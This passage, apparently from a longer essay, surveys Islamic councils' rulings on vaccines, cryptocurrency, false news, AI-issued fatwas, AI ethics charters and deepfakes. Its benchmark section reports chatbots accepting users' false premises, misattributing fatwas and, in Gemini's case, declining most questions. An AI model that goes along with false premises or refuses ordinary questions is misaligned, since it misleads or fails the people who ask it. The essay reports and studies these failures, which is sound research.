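The permission has not ended objections to the vaccine. When measles broke out in Sumenep, East Java, in 2025, a local MUI official asked the government to find a halal vaccine, according to Religion News Service's *Halal concerns drive vaccine hesitancy as Indonesia fights measles outbreak* (2025). AFP's *Vitamins over vaccines* found parents in Makassar still refusing on halal grounds in 2026. But WHO's *No child left behind* (2026) reports that first-dose coverage in mostly Christian Papua was only 46.2 per cent in 2024, so low coverage alone does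 not show that a fatwa discouraged vaccination.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

MUI's first COVID-19 ruling avoided a double message by declaring the Chinese vaccine Sinovac pure and halal on 11 January 2021, two days before President Joko Widodo received the country's first dose. In March, MUI ruled that AstraZeneca's vaccine was forbidden but permitted by necessity, as it had ruled for a vaccine in 2018. It held the vaccine to be forbidden because the manufacturer had used trypsin, an enzyme, from pig pancreas. AstraZeneca denied that its vaccine contained anything from pigs. Nahdlatul Ulama's scholars in East Java considered the vaccine pure, on the principle that a substance that has changed completely gets a new ruling.

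Other councils put more emphasis on permitting vaccination. The Emirati Fatwa Council held in December 2020 that Muslims could take a COVID-19 vaccine even if it contained pork gelatine. Malaysia's national fatwa conference went further and called vaccination obligatory for anyone the government told to have it.

Halal status was probably not the main obstacle to vaccination in Indonesia, because uptake remained low after MUI ruled Sinovac's vaccine halal. At the end of 2021 only 41 per cent of Indonesians had had two doses, a lower share than anywhere else in Southeast Asia except Timor-Leste and Myanmar. Supply and distance explain part of that. Higashikata also cites a February 2021 poll in which only 32.3 per cent of respondents trusted Sinovac's vaccine. Even fewer trusted AstraZeneca's, but MUI had not yet ruled on that vaccine, so a ruling cannot explain the difference.

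Higashikata's own analysis of 306 regions links vaccination rates to politics. In late 2021, regions where Widodo's margin in the 2019 election was one standard deviation larger had vaccinated about 3.5 percentage points more of their people. Regions where routine childhood immunisation was one standard deviation higher had vaccinated about 1.6 points more. These are correlations between regions and do not show why any individual accepted a dose. By the spring of 2022, the correlation with Widodo's margin was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that people in less supportive regions mostly delayed vaccination rather than refused it.

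Compulsion probably also had an effect. The government threatened people who refused vaccination with fines and loss of social assistance. Higashikata suggests that vaccination surged around Jakarta once residents had to use an app to prove they were vaccinated. The same threats made some people trust the programme less, according to interviews with 50 Indonesian women that he cites. The halal ruling removed one objection to the vaccine but could not make people trust the government offering it.

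### Cryptocurrency and smart contracts

Two councils that share the Shafi'i tradition reached different conclusions about cryptocurrency. In June 2020 the Shariah Advisory Council of Malaysia's Securities Commission, which is separate from the central bank's council, permitted investment and trading in digital assets on registered exchanges. It held that an unbacked currency such as Bitcoin is not money in Islamic law because no government issued it. The council classed such currencies as goods, which exempts them from the strict rules for exchanging money, but it held that those rules do cover tokens backed by gold, silver or ordinary currency.

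A national gathering of scholars convened by MUI issued a stricter ruling in November 2021. It forbade using cryptocurrency as money because of excessive uncertainty (*gharar*) and potential harm, and because Indonesian law makes the rupiah the only legal means of payment. It also forbade trading cryptocurrency as a commodity, since most coins lack a physical form, a definite value and other features that classical law requires of goods for sale. It allowed trade in crypto-assets that meet those requirements, have an underlying asset and bring a clear benefit.

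Both councils agreed that cryptocurrency was not lawful money. They disagreed over whether something that exists only as an entry in a shared record can be property, and over how much a regulated market protects buyers. Malaysia's scholars worked inside a regulator that had already brought digital assets under securities law, so they could rely on its rules for exchanges when they judged the risks.

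The ruling by the council of Malaysia's Securities Commission had a statute behind it. The Capital Markets and Services Act 2007 gives the council its own procedure for references from courts, and Mondaq expects the reasoning in the JRI case to extend to it. MUI's ruling had no statutory backing, and Indonesia's commodity regulator, which already licensed crypto exchanges, went on licensing them. Registered customers rose from about 11 million at the end of 2021 to nearly 17 million a year later. The value of their trades fell by more than half over the same year, but prices were collapsing worldwide, so the fall is weak evidence that investors were obeying MUI. The rise in customers does not show that pious Muslims ignored the ruling either, since the figures do not record who stayed away.

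The Gulf states chose different policies on cryptocurrency, and their regulators gave mainly financial reasons. Bahrain's central bank issued licensing rules in 2019, and Dubai set up a dedicated virtual-assets regulator in 2022. Kuwait banned cryptocurrency payments, investment and mining in 2023, citing the fight against money laundering.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy considered digital currencies at its session in Dubai in November 2019. Its resolution left open whether they are goods, a benefit or an investment asset, and called for more research. Resolution 230, from the same session, concerns smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. It covers how these contracts take effect and how the parties can cancel them.

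Cancellation is the difficult part for fiqh. Islamic law lets a buyer return defective goods and lets both parties undo a sale by agreement, but a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, may already have sent a payment that cannot be recalled. Programmers can add a waiting period or a second transaction that reverses the first, but a person still has to decide whether the goods are defective. A related question is who is bound when software trades unsupervised. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption in Islamic Financial Institutions*, by Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, places responsibility on the people or companies behind the software.

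### A fatwa against false news

In June 2017 MUI published Fatwa No. 24, on conduct on social media, at an event with the communications minister. It forbids Muslims to spread hoaxes, slander, hate speech and pornography, even when they mean well, and forbids earning a living by producing such material. It also tells readers to check a message's source, content and purpose, and warns that even a true story may be improper to share. The schools of Islamic law have never disagreed on most of this, because the Quran (49:6) tells believers to verify news from an unreliable source.

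No study has shown that the fatwa reduced false news. The Indonesian fact-checking group Mafindo recorded 997 hoaxes in 2018, 1,221 in 2019 and 2,298 in 2020. This rise gives no sign that the fatwa worked, but it does not prove that it failed, because it may reflect more checking, an election or a pandemic. Even a fall in false news would have been hard to credit to MUI, because the state was also prosecuting people for online falsehoods under its electronic information law. In August 2017 police announced arrests in a group called Saracen, which they accused of spreading hate speech and false stories for money.

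MUI's fatwa telling Muslims to verify what they shared lacked the outside checks and commercial incentives that had given its other rulings their force. A regulator can read a bank's contracts. An inspector can test a food company's products, and the company does not want to lose its halal label. A person forwarding a message at home faces no such check and has no label to lose. He also usually thinks the message is true, so a ban on spreading lies does not seem to apply to him. A year after the fatwa, rumours about pork in the measles vaccine were circulating in Aceh, and MUI's own finding on the vaccine's ingredients helped to make them believable.

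## Whether an AI system may give religious rulings

People now put religious questions to chatbots. In September 2025, Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, issued *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء* ("The Ruling on Using AI Applications to Seek a Fatwa") in response to someone who often asked several AI applications for rulings on everyday problems and wanted to know whether this was allowed. Islamic bodies hold that a believer may not treat a chatbot's reply as a fatwa, and they have been more definite on this than on any other question about AI.

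Those who say an AI system may not give religious rulings offer two kinds of reason. One is that chatbots make mistakes, which better models might stop making. The other is that a mufti must be an accountable person of known character who understands the asker's situation, and greater accuracy would not make software such a person.

### The rulings

Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama ruled on the question at its national conference of scholars in 2023. According to *The Potentials and Limitations of Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Legal Methodology*, by Azman, Azis and Rofandi, the conference decided that Muslims may not use the output of programs such as ChatGPT as guidance in religious matters, because nobody can vouch for it. These programs choose words by probability, so the same question can produce different answers. The conference also held that AI is inanimate and cannot meet the conditions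 for a mufti, or for a *mujtahid*, a jurist qualified to practise ijtihad.

Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, started from the presumption of permissibility. He held that AI is lawful in itself and that each use is judged by its purpose, on a scale from obligatory to forbidden. He ruled that relying on AI for a fatwa is not permissible, because no program has "so far" matched a human with a mufti's full training who can adjust a ruling to the time, place and particular case. The words "so far" leave room for a later mufti to reconsider. He accepted that some applications perform as well as human experts, but only in limited fields far from issuing fatwas.

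The statement with the widest backing came from a November 2026 meeting in Istanbul hosted by Diyanet, Turkey's state directorate of religious affairs. Malatya Haber's *Uluslararası Fetva Kurulları İstişare Toplantısı* (2026) counts 100 representatives from 52 countries, including ministers of religious affairs, national muftis and heads of fatwa councils. According to Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026), their closing declaration said that people should not see AI applications as a *fetva makamı*, an office or authority that issues fatwas. On its natural reading, the declaration denies chatbots that position even when their answers are correct.

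In July 2026, the UAE Fatwa Council told the public to get rulings only from official national institutions, according to Ata's Gulf News report *Seeking a fatwa?*. The council warned against websites, social media, anonymous accounts and unlicensed individuals, and did not mention AI. Anyone who followed this advice would not ask ChatGPT for a ruling, but the advice leaves room for an AI service run by a government department, because the council's concern was whether the source was official.

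These statements cover only what believers may rely on and place no duty on the companies that make chatbots. Under the gazetting rule in Malaysia's federal territories, a chatbot's answer already has no legal standing, however scholarly it is.

### How often chatbots get Islamic law wrong

Researchers can test Nahdlatul Ulama's claim that the output is unreliable. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) draws 271 questions and answers from 38 legal texts, written over 1,200 years by jurists of four Sunni and three Shia schools, and turns them into 718 test items in three tiers. The easiest items test facts, such as who wrote a book. Items in the middle tier require answers such as the full list of conditions for a contract. The hardest require a model to find the legal cause behind a rule, extend it by analogy or combine the views of several schools. Nine leading models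 of the time answered without searching for sources, and human experts and another AI model graded the answers.

The best model answered 67.65 per cent correctly and hallucinated (made up or misstated material) in 21.25 per cent of cases. Several models scored below 35 per cent and hallucinated in more than 55 per cent. Worked examples in the prompt improved only two of the nine models by more than 1 per cent. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that the models were trained on too little Islamic law, and that developers need to train them on much larger collections of legal texts.

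The models also tended to go along with false premises, which some test questions contained. A user might ask, for example, why the Majalla makes owners pay for everything their animals do, when Article 94 provides the opposite. Six of the nine models accepted false premises more than 40 per cent of the time, and the worst did so 86.27 per cent of the time. This is a serious fault in a religious adviser, because the people who most need a ruling are the least likely to notice a mistake in their question, which a mufti would correct before answering.

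The models did worse on the middle tier than on the hardest one. Hallucination reached 73 per cent on some tasks that required exact knowledge of a text. Elmahjub and colleagues suggest that on the harder tasks a model can draw on general patterns and write at length, which makes it look more competent than it is. If so, some of the higher scores may reflect how hard it is to grade a fluent essay. A list of contract conditions is easier to mark because each condition is either in the book or not.

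These figures are out of date because the paper appeared in February 2026 and omits the strongest current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. There is some reason to expect improvement, since models that accepted fewer false premises also scored higher overall (a correlation of −0.87). Both faults may therefore shrink together, although nine models are a small sample. The researchers kept 80 per cent of the test private, so developers cannot train on most of the questions, and running it on newer models would show how much has changed.

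Many people also use chatbots that can search for information, which the benchmark did not allow. Search reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Elmahjub and colleagues describe an earlier test of American legal research tools in which Lexis+ AI, which searches a legal database, was accurate 65 per cent of the time and hallucinated 17 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was accurate 49 per cent of the time and hallucinated 43 per cent of the time.

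Two older tests of AI models on Islamic law had very different results. One, FiqhQA, has 960 questions and answers on worship, covering the four Sunni schools. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 46 per cent right in English but only 28 per cent in Arabic, and did better on Hanafi law than on Maliki law. Google's Gemini declined to answer 90 per cent of the time and was wrong in only 1 per cent of cases. A developer can therefore avoid nearly all errors with a model that rarely answers, but few people would use it. The other test used multiple-choice questions about inheritance, where the law assigns fixed shares to relatives, and models could reach high accuracy.

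*Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) compares a chatbot's answers with fatwas issued by scholars. Jan collected fourteen fatwas on yoga from public websites and, in June 2025, asked GPT-4o a version of each question. By Jan's count, the model got six right and eight wrong. Its mistakes tended to be permissive. It played down prohibitions, relied on media articles instead of official opinions, and sometimes reported that a scholar had issued no fatwa on yoga when one existed.

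Fourteen questions on one subject cannot establish an error rate, and Jan limits the findings to GPT-4o. Scholars also disagree about yoga, so a permissive answer may be a respectable opinion. But attributing that opinion to a scholar who forbade yoga is a plain mistake. Errors on the permissive side also matter because a user who hopes to hear that something is allowed has little reason to check the answer.

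The evidence supports Nahdlatul Ulama's objection for the models that researchers tested, but it does not show whether the objection still holds for the newest ones. A ruling based only on the models' unreliability needs new evidence each time they improve.

### What a correct answer would still lack

Muftis make mistakes too, and Islamic law does not disqualify them for it. Azman and colleagues quote a hadith that promises a judge who reasons carefully two rewards if his ruling is right and one if it is wrong. Jurists who accept a scholar's honest errors therefore need a reason other than fallibility to reject a chatbot that errs no more often.

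That reason lies in the conditions for practising ijtihad. Azman and colleagues list eight, which they take from Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a jurist and theologian who died in 1210. Six concern knowledge and skill, including command of Arabic and an understanding of both the purposes of the law and the circumstances of the people it addresses. A model's answers might one day suggest that it meets these six. The other two require a person who is accountable (*mukallaf*) and of good character. Software has no duties before God and will not answer to him for a bad ruling, so it fails the accountability condition however well it performs.

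Cholil Nafis, a senior figure in MUI, argues instead that AI lacks the consciousness needed to make a legal ruling. This argument is easier to challenge, because philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. The jurists' definition of an accountable person does not depend on that dispute. A ten-year-old is conscious and may know a great deal of law, but is not yet accountable and cannot serve as a mufti.

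Understanding the asker's situation is partly a skill. When a man asks a mufti about a divorce he pronounced in anger, the mufti needs to know what the man said, what he meant and whether he had said it before. A chatbot that answers at once will miss these details. A developer could train it to ask for them, but it may still fail to notice that the man is hiding something. Muftis who worked by post had the same difficulty. Rashid Rida answered readers in Java and Kazan whom he could not question face to face, and his replies were still accepted as fatwas.

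Believers have also long followed rulings they found in books. Although a book, like an AI system, is not accountable for a ruling, a book of fatwas records the opinion of someone who was. A user can likewise trace a chatbot's answer to a mufti if it quotes a published fatwa and names the source, but no mufti has given an answer that the chatbot newly composes from many texts. Al-Muti'i's defence of the phonograph in 1906 depended on a similar link, since he argued that the machine carried a real reciter's voice.

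Jan concludes that text generated from statistical patterns has no standing as a fatwa, even when it happens to agree with a scholar's. This lack of standing may make little practical difference when the answer is right, because the user does what a mufti would have advised anyway, but it matters much more when the answer is wrong, because no qualified person has taken responsibility for it.

A mufti can supply what is missing by checking an AI draft and issuing it as his own. Azman and colleagues accept roughly this arrangement, with AI as a supervised tool for finding evidence, tracing hadiths and comparing the schools. Their example is a fatwa on gold trading and deposits that MUI's National Sharia Board issued in February 2026. In their view, AI could gather what the schools had written about the sale and delivery of gold, but jurists had to judge how the business works and whether it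 serves the public. Such review takes time, however, and people like chatbots because they answer immediately at any hour. A mufti who approved hundreds of drafts a day would be issuing answers he had barely read.

### What the institutions are building

Religious institutions want to use AI as well as warn against it. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched a virtual mufti in 2019, which at first answered common questions about prayer. MUI's own project, MUI GPT, dates from July 2026. The Qatar Computing Research Institute is building a collection of classical Arabic texts for its Fanar model, and a Malaysian company markets its chatbot NurAI as Sharia-aligned. *Yapay Zekâ Teknolojilerinin Fetva Hizmetlerine Potansiyel Katkıları* (Çelik, 2025) examines what AI could contribute to Diyanet's fatwa service.

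At the Istanbul meeting, Diyanet's president, Safi Arpaguş, also warned that uncontrolled digital media were polluting religious knowledge, and he called for a trusted digital platform to counter the confusion over fatwas (Haberler, *Diyanet Başkanı Arpaguş, fetva karmaşasına karşı dijital platform çağrısı yaptı*, 2026).

Whether such projects contradict the rulings depends on what the software does. A service that matches a question to an answer scholars have already approved works like an index to a book of fatwas, and the scholars remain responsible for the content. MUI GPT would fit this description if it returned MUI's fatwas word for word. If it composed new answers under MUI's name, Nahdlatul Ulama's objections would apply to it as much as to ChatGPT, and a mistake could do more damage because users would have more reason to trust the answer.

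Even a summary of a genuine fatwa can mislead. Some Indonesian parents repeated only the first half of MUI's 2018 ruling on the measles vaccine, and a program that shortened the ruling could leave out the second half for everyone who asked. Testers should check whether a system both finds the right ruling and keeps the conditions attached to it.

Official systems may also narrow the range of opinion. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on one body's fatwas could create a "legal monoculture". In Indonesia, a single official chatbot built on MUI's fatwas would make the views of Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah harder to find. When the councils tell people to avoid chatbots and use official sources, they protect the public from bad advice but also protect their own position. Their arguments may still be sound, but outsiders should test a council's system as strictly as a commercial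 one.

### Whether councils should keep to religious uses

Some argue that religious bodies should rule on AI only where people use it for religious purposes, such as issuing fatwas, writing sermons, teaching Quran recitation or checking hadiths. Muftis know better than anyone what a fatwa requires, but they have no special knowledge of credit scoring or factory robots. Commercial rules also apply to non-Muslims, who have no reason to accept a mufti's authority.

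The view has some support in Islamic tradition. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet doubted that growers needed to pollinate their date palms by hand. They stopped, the crop was poor, and he told them they knew their worldly affairs best. The old division between the jurists' *fiqh* and the ruler's *siyasa* also left much of public administration to the ruler.

The reply is that this limit leaves out most of the harm. A lender's software may reject a loan application for a bad reason, a hospital's system may misread a scan, and a forged video may ruin a reputation, all without anyone asking a religious question. Fiqh has also never been limited to worship. The jurists who wrote about prayer also wrote about defective goods, collapsing walls and wells in the road. A council that dealt only with fatwas and sermons could not advise a Muslim engineer who wanted to know whether she can work on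 a surveillance system.

Dar al-Ifta has not accepted the limit. Its general rule, that each use of AI has the same legal grade as its purpose, covers commerce and policing as well as worship. Dar al-Ifta has also issued a separate fatwa on using AI to monitor employees.

The strongest arguments for restraint concern what councils know and the legal force of their views. A council that knows little about hiring software can consult specialists, as the medical councils did. It can also advise Muslims about the software without asking the state to impose its view on everyone else. Several councils have given such advice, and by 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy had ruled on AI in general.

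## General rulings and charters on AI

In January 2023 Abdallah bin Bayyah, the first chair of the Emirati Fatwa Council, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at a Vatican ceremony with Catholic and Jewish leaders. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched the Call in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and other partners. Signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

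Bin Bayyah signed as head of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which promotes interfaith dialogue, and his signature was not a fatwa. Others had settled the wording three years earlier. His signature suggests that a leading jurist found nothing in the six principles that a Muslim should reject. It does not show how he would have derived them from Islamic sources, or whether he would have chosen the same six. Over the next two years, Muslim organisations wrote their own texts.

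### The Jeddah Declaration

In July 2024 the human rights commission (IPHRC) of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), which also includes the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, adopted the *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The commission begins by describing free will and intelligence as God's gifts to human beings as his deputies on earth, and treats them as principles for regulating AI. It adds that AI is not inherently incompatible with Islam but cannot replace human beings.

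After that, the commission relies mostly on international human rights law. It takes its description of AI from a Stanford study and an American textbook. Its call for governments to stop using AI systems that do not comply with human rights law follows the UN General Assembly's March 2024 AI resolution almost word for word.

The commission departs from UN language most clearly on sex and the family. It wants OIC states to defend their opposition to "sexual orientation and gender identity" in negotiations on a global digital agreement, and it warns that online health services could help people have abortions without the state's knowledge. It appeals to Islamic principles and family values in general to support these positions, without citing a jurist or working through a legal argument. In its most practical proposal, which is secular, it asks states only to consider setting up independent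 national bodies with the power to audit AI systems and compensate victims.

The commission also urged the International Islamic Fiqh Academy to study AI, so that Muslims would not break Islamic law by accident. An Academy official had spoken at the debate that led to the Declaration, and the Academy ruled on AI ten months later. But its resolution does not list the Declaration among the documents its members had reviewed, so it is unclear how much the request influenced the ruling.

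### The Riyadh Charter

The Academy listed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World. Its main author is ICESCO, an educational, scientific and cultural organisation of Muslim countries modelled on UNESCO. ICESCO's executive council approved an outline in December 2022, when the charter was also meant to cover the metaverse. Officials and experts from 23 member states discussed the charter in Muscat in July 2024, and a workshop for Africa and Latin America followed in Rabat.

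ICESCO and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) launched the Riyadh Charter for AI in Riyadh in September 2024, according to ICESCO's *At the Global AI Summit* (2024). Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reported in March 2025 that all 53 ICESCO member states had approved it. ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement in December 2025 to put the charter into practice (ICESCO, 2025).

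Member states' approval of the charter placed no legal duty on any company. A readiness index, launched later in Baku, may have more practical effect, because governments dislike ranking low. Leaders MENA reported that an SDAIA spokesman said there that the index would turn the charter's principles into measurable indicators of countries' readiness and progress in adopting AI. Depending on the indicators, a country could improve its score by using more AI, whether or not it used AI ethically.

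ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper on how the charter was drafted, criticizes earlier AI charters for presenting their principles as universal while ignoring local cultures, being too general because they try to fit every sector, and treating public and commercial uses of AI alike. It also names several of those charters as inspiration, including the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. The Saudi newspaper Okaz presents the charter as a result of Saudi work that had supported UNESCO's recommendation.

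The table sets the main principles in ICESCO's paper beside their nearest equivalents.

| Riyadh Charter | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity, fairness | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination; dignity as an underlying value |
| Well-being, solidarity | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Sustainability |
| Precautionary prudence, resilience | Robustness, security and safety | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security |
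| Human control | Human oversight, as part of respect for rights | Human oversight and determination |
| Accountability, redress and compensation | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
| Truth and authenticity | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Wisdom and competence in developers and users | No separate principle | No separate principle |

Most of the rows match closely. Solidarity and prudence are less common in such lists, but both appear in the 2018 Montreal Declaration, a Canadian text that ICESCO also names as a model. The last two rows differ more. ICESCO presents truth and authenticity as a new standard that goes beyond transparency. A developer could explain exactly how a chatbot works and still fall short of this standard if the chatbot filled an encyclopedia with plausible errors. The principles on wisdom and competence apply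 to the people who make and use AI, as well as to the systems. Islamic ethics has a long tradition of writing about character, as does Aristotelian ethics.

ICESCO's own criticisms apply to much of its charter. Its principle of "fairness", for example, is as general as the OECD's. The charter could avoid these criticisms by applying its principles to ICESCO's own fields of education, science and culture. A rule on whether a school may use AI to mark an essay on religion would be both specific and local.

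### Resolution 258

The Academy considered AI at its 26th session, in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025. Its members had 33 research papers before them, according to ICESCO. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, presented the charter to the AI session and chaired the committee that drafted its decisions. By ICESCO's account, scholars there wanted the Academy to include the charter in its final recommendations and send it to all 57 OIC states. In the resolution, the Academy noted that it had reviewed the charter, but did not adopt or recommend it.

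The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is less than a page long. The Academy describes AI as technology that simulates human intelligence and brings many benefits and some potential harms. It holds that developing and using AI are permissible by default, subject to six conditions.

The first condition is that the purpose, use, funding and outcomes of the system must be lawful. Ranking applicants is a lawful purpose, but the company might have to turn away a brewery as a customer. If the company had borrowed at interest, it would also seem to fail the condition as written, as would many of the world's AI companies. The Academy does not say whether it intended that, or how a developer can answer for outcomes once other people run the software. The Academy's test for blocking the means permits a means that rarely leads to evil, but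 this condition has no such exception.

The Academy also requires AI to bring benefit and prevent harm. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants could test whether the rankings predict good work and whether they shut out people who would have done well. But the Academy doesn't say how to measure benefit or whose benefit counts, so there is no agreed way to weigh the employer's saved time against a rejected applicant's lost wages.

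This second condition also changes the presumption it qualifies, since a new thing ordinarily need not be useful to be lawful. If AI has to bring benefit to be permissible, the burden of proof seems to move from its critics to its developer. The Academy did not require video games to bring benefit. In a resolution from the same session, published in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News Issue N57* (2025), it allowed people to play them as long as they avoid prohibited content and various harms. The Academy may simply have written the AI condition loosely, but as worded it could make a chatbot with no benefit unlawful.

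The third condition, that AI must not insult or abuse beliefs, religions or religious symbols, hardly concerns the ranking software but matters a great deal for chatbots. A developer would need to train the model to refuse to mock the Prophet and, because the Academy refers to "religions" in the plural, presumably Hindu gods as well. The Academy does not distinguish insult from criticism. A student may ask why some historians doubt a hadith, or how Sunni and Shia scholars have attacked one another's doctrines, and an honest answer will offend somebody. The Academy also does not say whether the developer is at fault when a user tricks the model into an insult.

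Under the fourth condition, AI must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms. The Kuala Lumpur company would have to secure the applicants' CVs. The resolution does not specify whether the company needs their consent, how long it may keep the files or whether it may train a new model on them. The Academy had reviewed its 1988 resolution on moral rights, which treats copyright and patents as property that others may not violate. That seems relevant to developers who train models on copyrighted books, but the Academy draws no conclusion about them.

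The fifth condition rules out threats to individual, societal or national security. Developers could meet part of it by testing whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers. But governments usually decide what threatens national security, and many would say that reading citizens' messages protects it. Such surveillance could satisfy the fifth condition while breaching the fourth, and the Academy does not rank the two. The Academy also does not mention military AI, although the OIC's human rights commission had warned about autonomous weapons a year earlier.

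Finally, the Academy requires honesty, proper documentation and transparency in the use of AI. An employer should presumably tell applicants that software is ranking them and keep records of how it does so. "Documentation" could mean technical records or citing the sources of an answer, and the second meaning would suit a religious chatbot better. The Academy does not specify who may see the records or how much a company may keep secret.

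The Academy's six conditions have some surprising omissions. None mentions bias, so an applicant whom software marks down for her ethnicity would have to rely on the general wording about harm and rights. None requires a human to review decisions, although the earlier medical rulings left findings such as death to human specialists. The Academy had divided IVF into cases but did not do so for AI, so the same conditions apply to a spam filter and a system that selects bombing targets.

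It asked nothing of legislators on AI, though it was more specific in other resolutions that week. It told "concerned authorities" to legislate on donated breast milk for premature babies, and recommended laws to reduce the risks of video games.

Another Doha resolution could help put Resolution 258 into practice. In it, the Academy held that the Sharia boards of Islamic financial institutions must comply with its resolutions. An Islamic bank that buys credit-scoring software would therefore, in the Academy's view, have to consider the six conditions. Whether the law requires this depends on the country, and in Malaysia the central bank's own council has final authority.

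### Whether the study has followed

Besides setting conditions, the Academy recommended holding specialised symposiums on AI's development and ethics and studying whether to grant AI legal personality. The papers at the Doha session had already discussed legal personality at length. *Kerangka Fiqh Bagi Kecerdasan Buatan Dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 33 papers and found that most of the scholars rejected AI as a legal subject because it lacks the capacity that Islamic law requires. The Academy left the question for further study instead of adopting that view in Doha.

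There has been no public sign of the study. The Academy's governing bureau met in May 2026 to review its activities and prepare the next session, but the report by the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2026) does not mention the study. A month earlier, the Academy's secretary-general chaired a session on AI and coexistence at a conference in Fez, but a Moroccan university hosted the event.

The Academy returned to AI at its 27th session, held in Putrajaya, Malaysia, from 30 November to 3 December 2026. The Egyptian newspaper Youm7 (2026) reported that about 275 scholars and specialists took part, with 139 papers on seven subjects, including AI. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, who had ruled against seeking fatwas from chatbots, helped draft the resolutions. Youm7 published its report on the closing session on 4 December, but the Academy's detailed resolutions can take longer to appear.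 A ruling on legal personality may therefore be close, but Resolution 258 remains the Academy's position until it publishes one.

### What is Islamic about these texts

Resolution 258 is more recognizably Islamic than the Riyadh Charter's list of principles. The Academy starts from the presumption of permissibility, restates the maxim on harm and asks about the source of a developer's money. Apart from a general aim of preventing harm, ordinary AI ethics codes include none of these. The Charter lists privacy, security and transparency, which appear in nearly all such codes.

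The texts can still matter to Muslims despite their common content. A believer who already accepts that companies should protect data may take the duty more seriously if she thinks God requires it. In Doha, AlMalik made the larger claim that ICESCO wrote its charter because existing ones had failed to consider the values of the Islamic world. To support that claim, the charter would have to lead to different decisions in at least some cases, which principles this general rarely do.

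Many scholars think the purposes of the law (*maqasid*) could provide what is missing. Ashaari and colleagues found that the Doha papers contained mainly legal arguments and dealt with ethics implicitly, through the purposes. Astro Awani's *UIAM anjur Persidangan Antarabangsa Fiqh Islam Ke-7* reported that the International Islamic University Malaysia held a conference in November 2026, with scholars from 31 countries, to develop an approach to AI based on the purposes. Resolution 258 does not name the purposes, although the Academy's resolution on video games lists all five as interests that a game must not harm.

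### Deepfakes and the protection of honour

The argument for using the purposes of Islamic law is that a jurist who knows why a rule exists can work out how to extend it and what to do when it conflicts with another. Deepfakes, AI-made videos or recordings of real people, are a good test of this approach because no classical text mentions them.

A jurist would begin with the interest at stake. Suppose a man uses an app to make a sexual video of a colleague and sends it to her relatives. The video attacks her honour. The classical list of five purposes does not include honour, but some jurists, including al-Subki in the fourteenth century, added it as a sixth. Others protect it as part of lineage. In his farewell sermon, the Prophet declared life, property and honour inviolable. If the woman's husband believes the video and denies that he is their child's father, the video also damages lineage.

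The jurist would then look for specific rules that protect the same interest. The Quran (24:4) prescribes eighty lashes for a person who accuses a chaste woman of unlawful sex without producing four witnesses. A forged video seems a more convincing accusation than words. But most schools apply the fixed punishment only to an explicit accusation, while Malikis extend it to a clear insinuation. Many jurists would therefore hesitate to impose it for an image and leave the penalty to a judge's or legislator's discretion. They would still agree that making and sending the video is forbidden.

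The app itself falls under the principle of blocking the means. If people use it almost entirely to undress women in photographs, it leads to evil "in most cases" and a jurist can forbid making or selling it. A film studio's tool for making a consenting actor look younger rarely does such harm and stays lawful. People who pass a video on share the blame, and perhaps those who run the software that spreads it do too. Meerangani, Harun and Mansor point out in *Prinsip Fiqh Dalam Penyebaran Maklumat Berasaskan Kecerdasan Buatan (AI) Di Media Sosial* that automated systems on social media filter and amplify content as well as generate it.

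Under this reasoning, a label reading "made with AI" would cure the deception in the man's deepfake but would not help the woman much, because the picture also injures her honour. An approach based on transparency alone would not address that injury.

The purposes of Islamic law lead to a sound answer here, though people can also reach it without them. Secular legislators in the United States did so in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish realistic sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The purposes are useful in this case because they give Muslim jurists a route to the answer through their own law.

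### Whether the purposes can justify anything

A satirist might make a deepfake that shows a minister asleep during a debate on flood relief. The minister can say that the video injures his honour. His government can add that mocking officials weakens public order, which protects life and property. The satirist can answer that exposing a negligent minister also protects lives. Both sides can appeal to the purposes of Islamic law, so those purposes alone do not determine who is right.

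Critics think this happens often. Protecting life, mind and property covers nearly everything a government does, so an official can defend a facial-recognition network on the grounds that it prevents murder, and an opponent can attack it on the grounds that it intimidates people. In *A History of Islamic Legal Theories* (1997), the historian Wael Hallaq called twentieth-century reformers who relied heavily on public benefit "religious utilitarians", and argued that their theories made little use of the religious texts. Much earlier, the Hanbali jurist al-Tufi (died 1316) argued in his commentary on the hadith against harm that public benefit should prevail over other texts in matters outside worship. Few jurists followed him, because the law would then depend on whoever defined the benefit.

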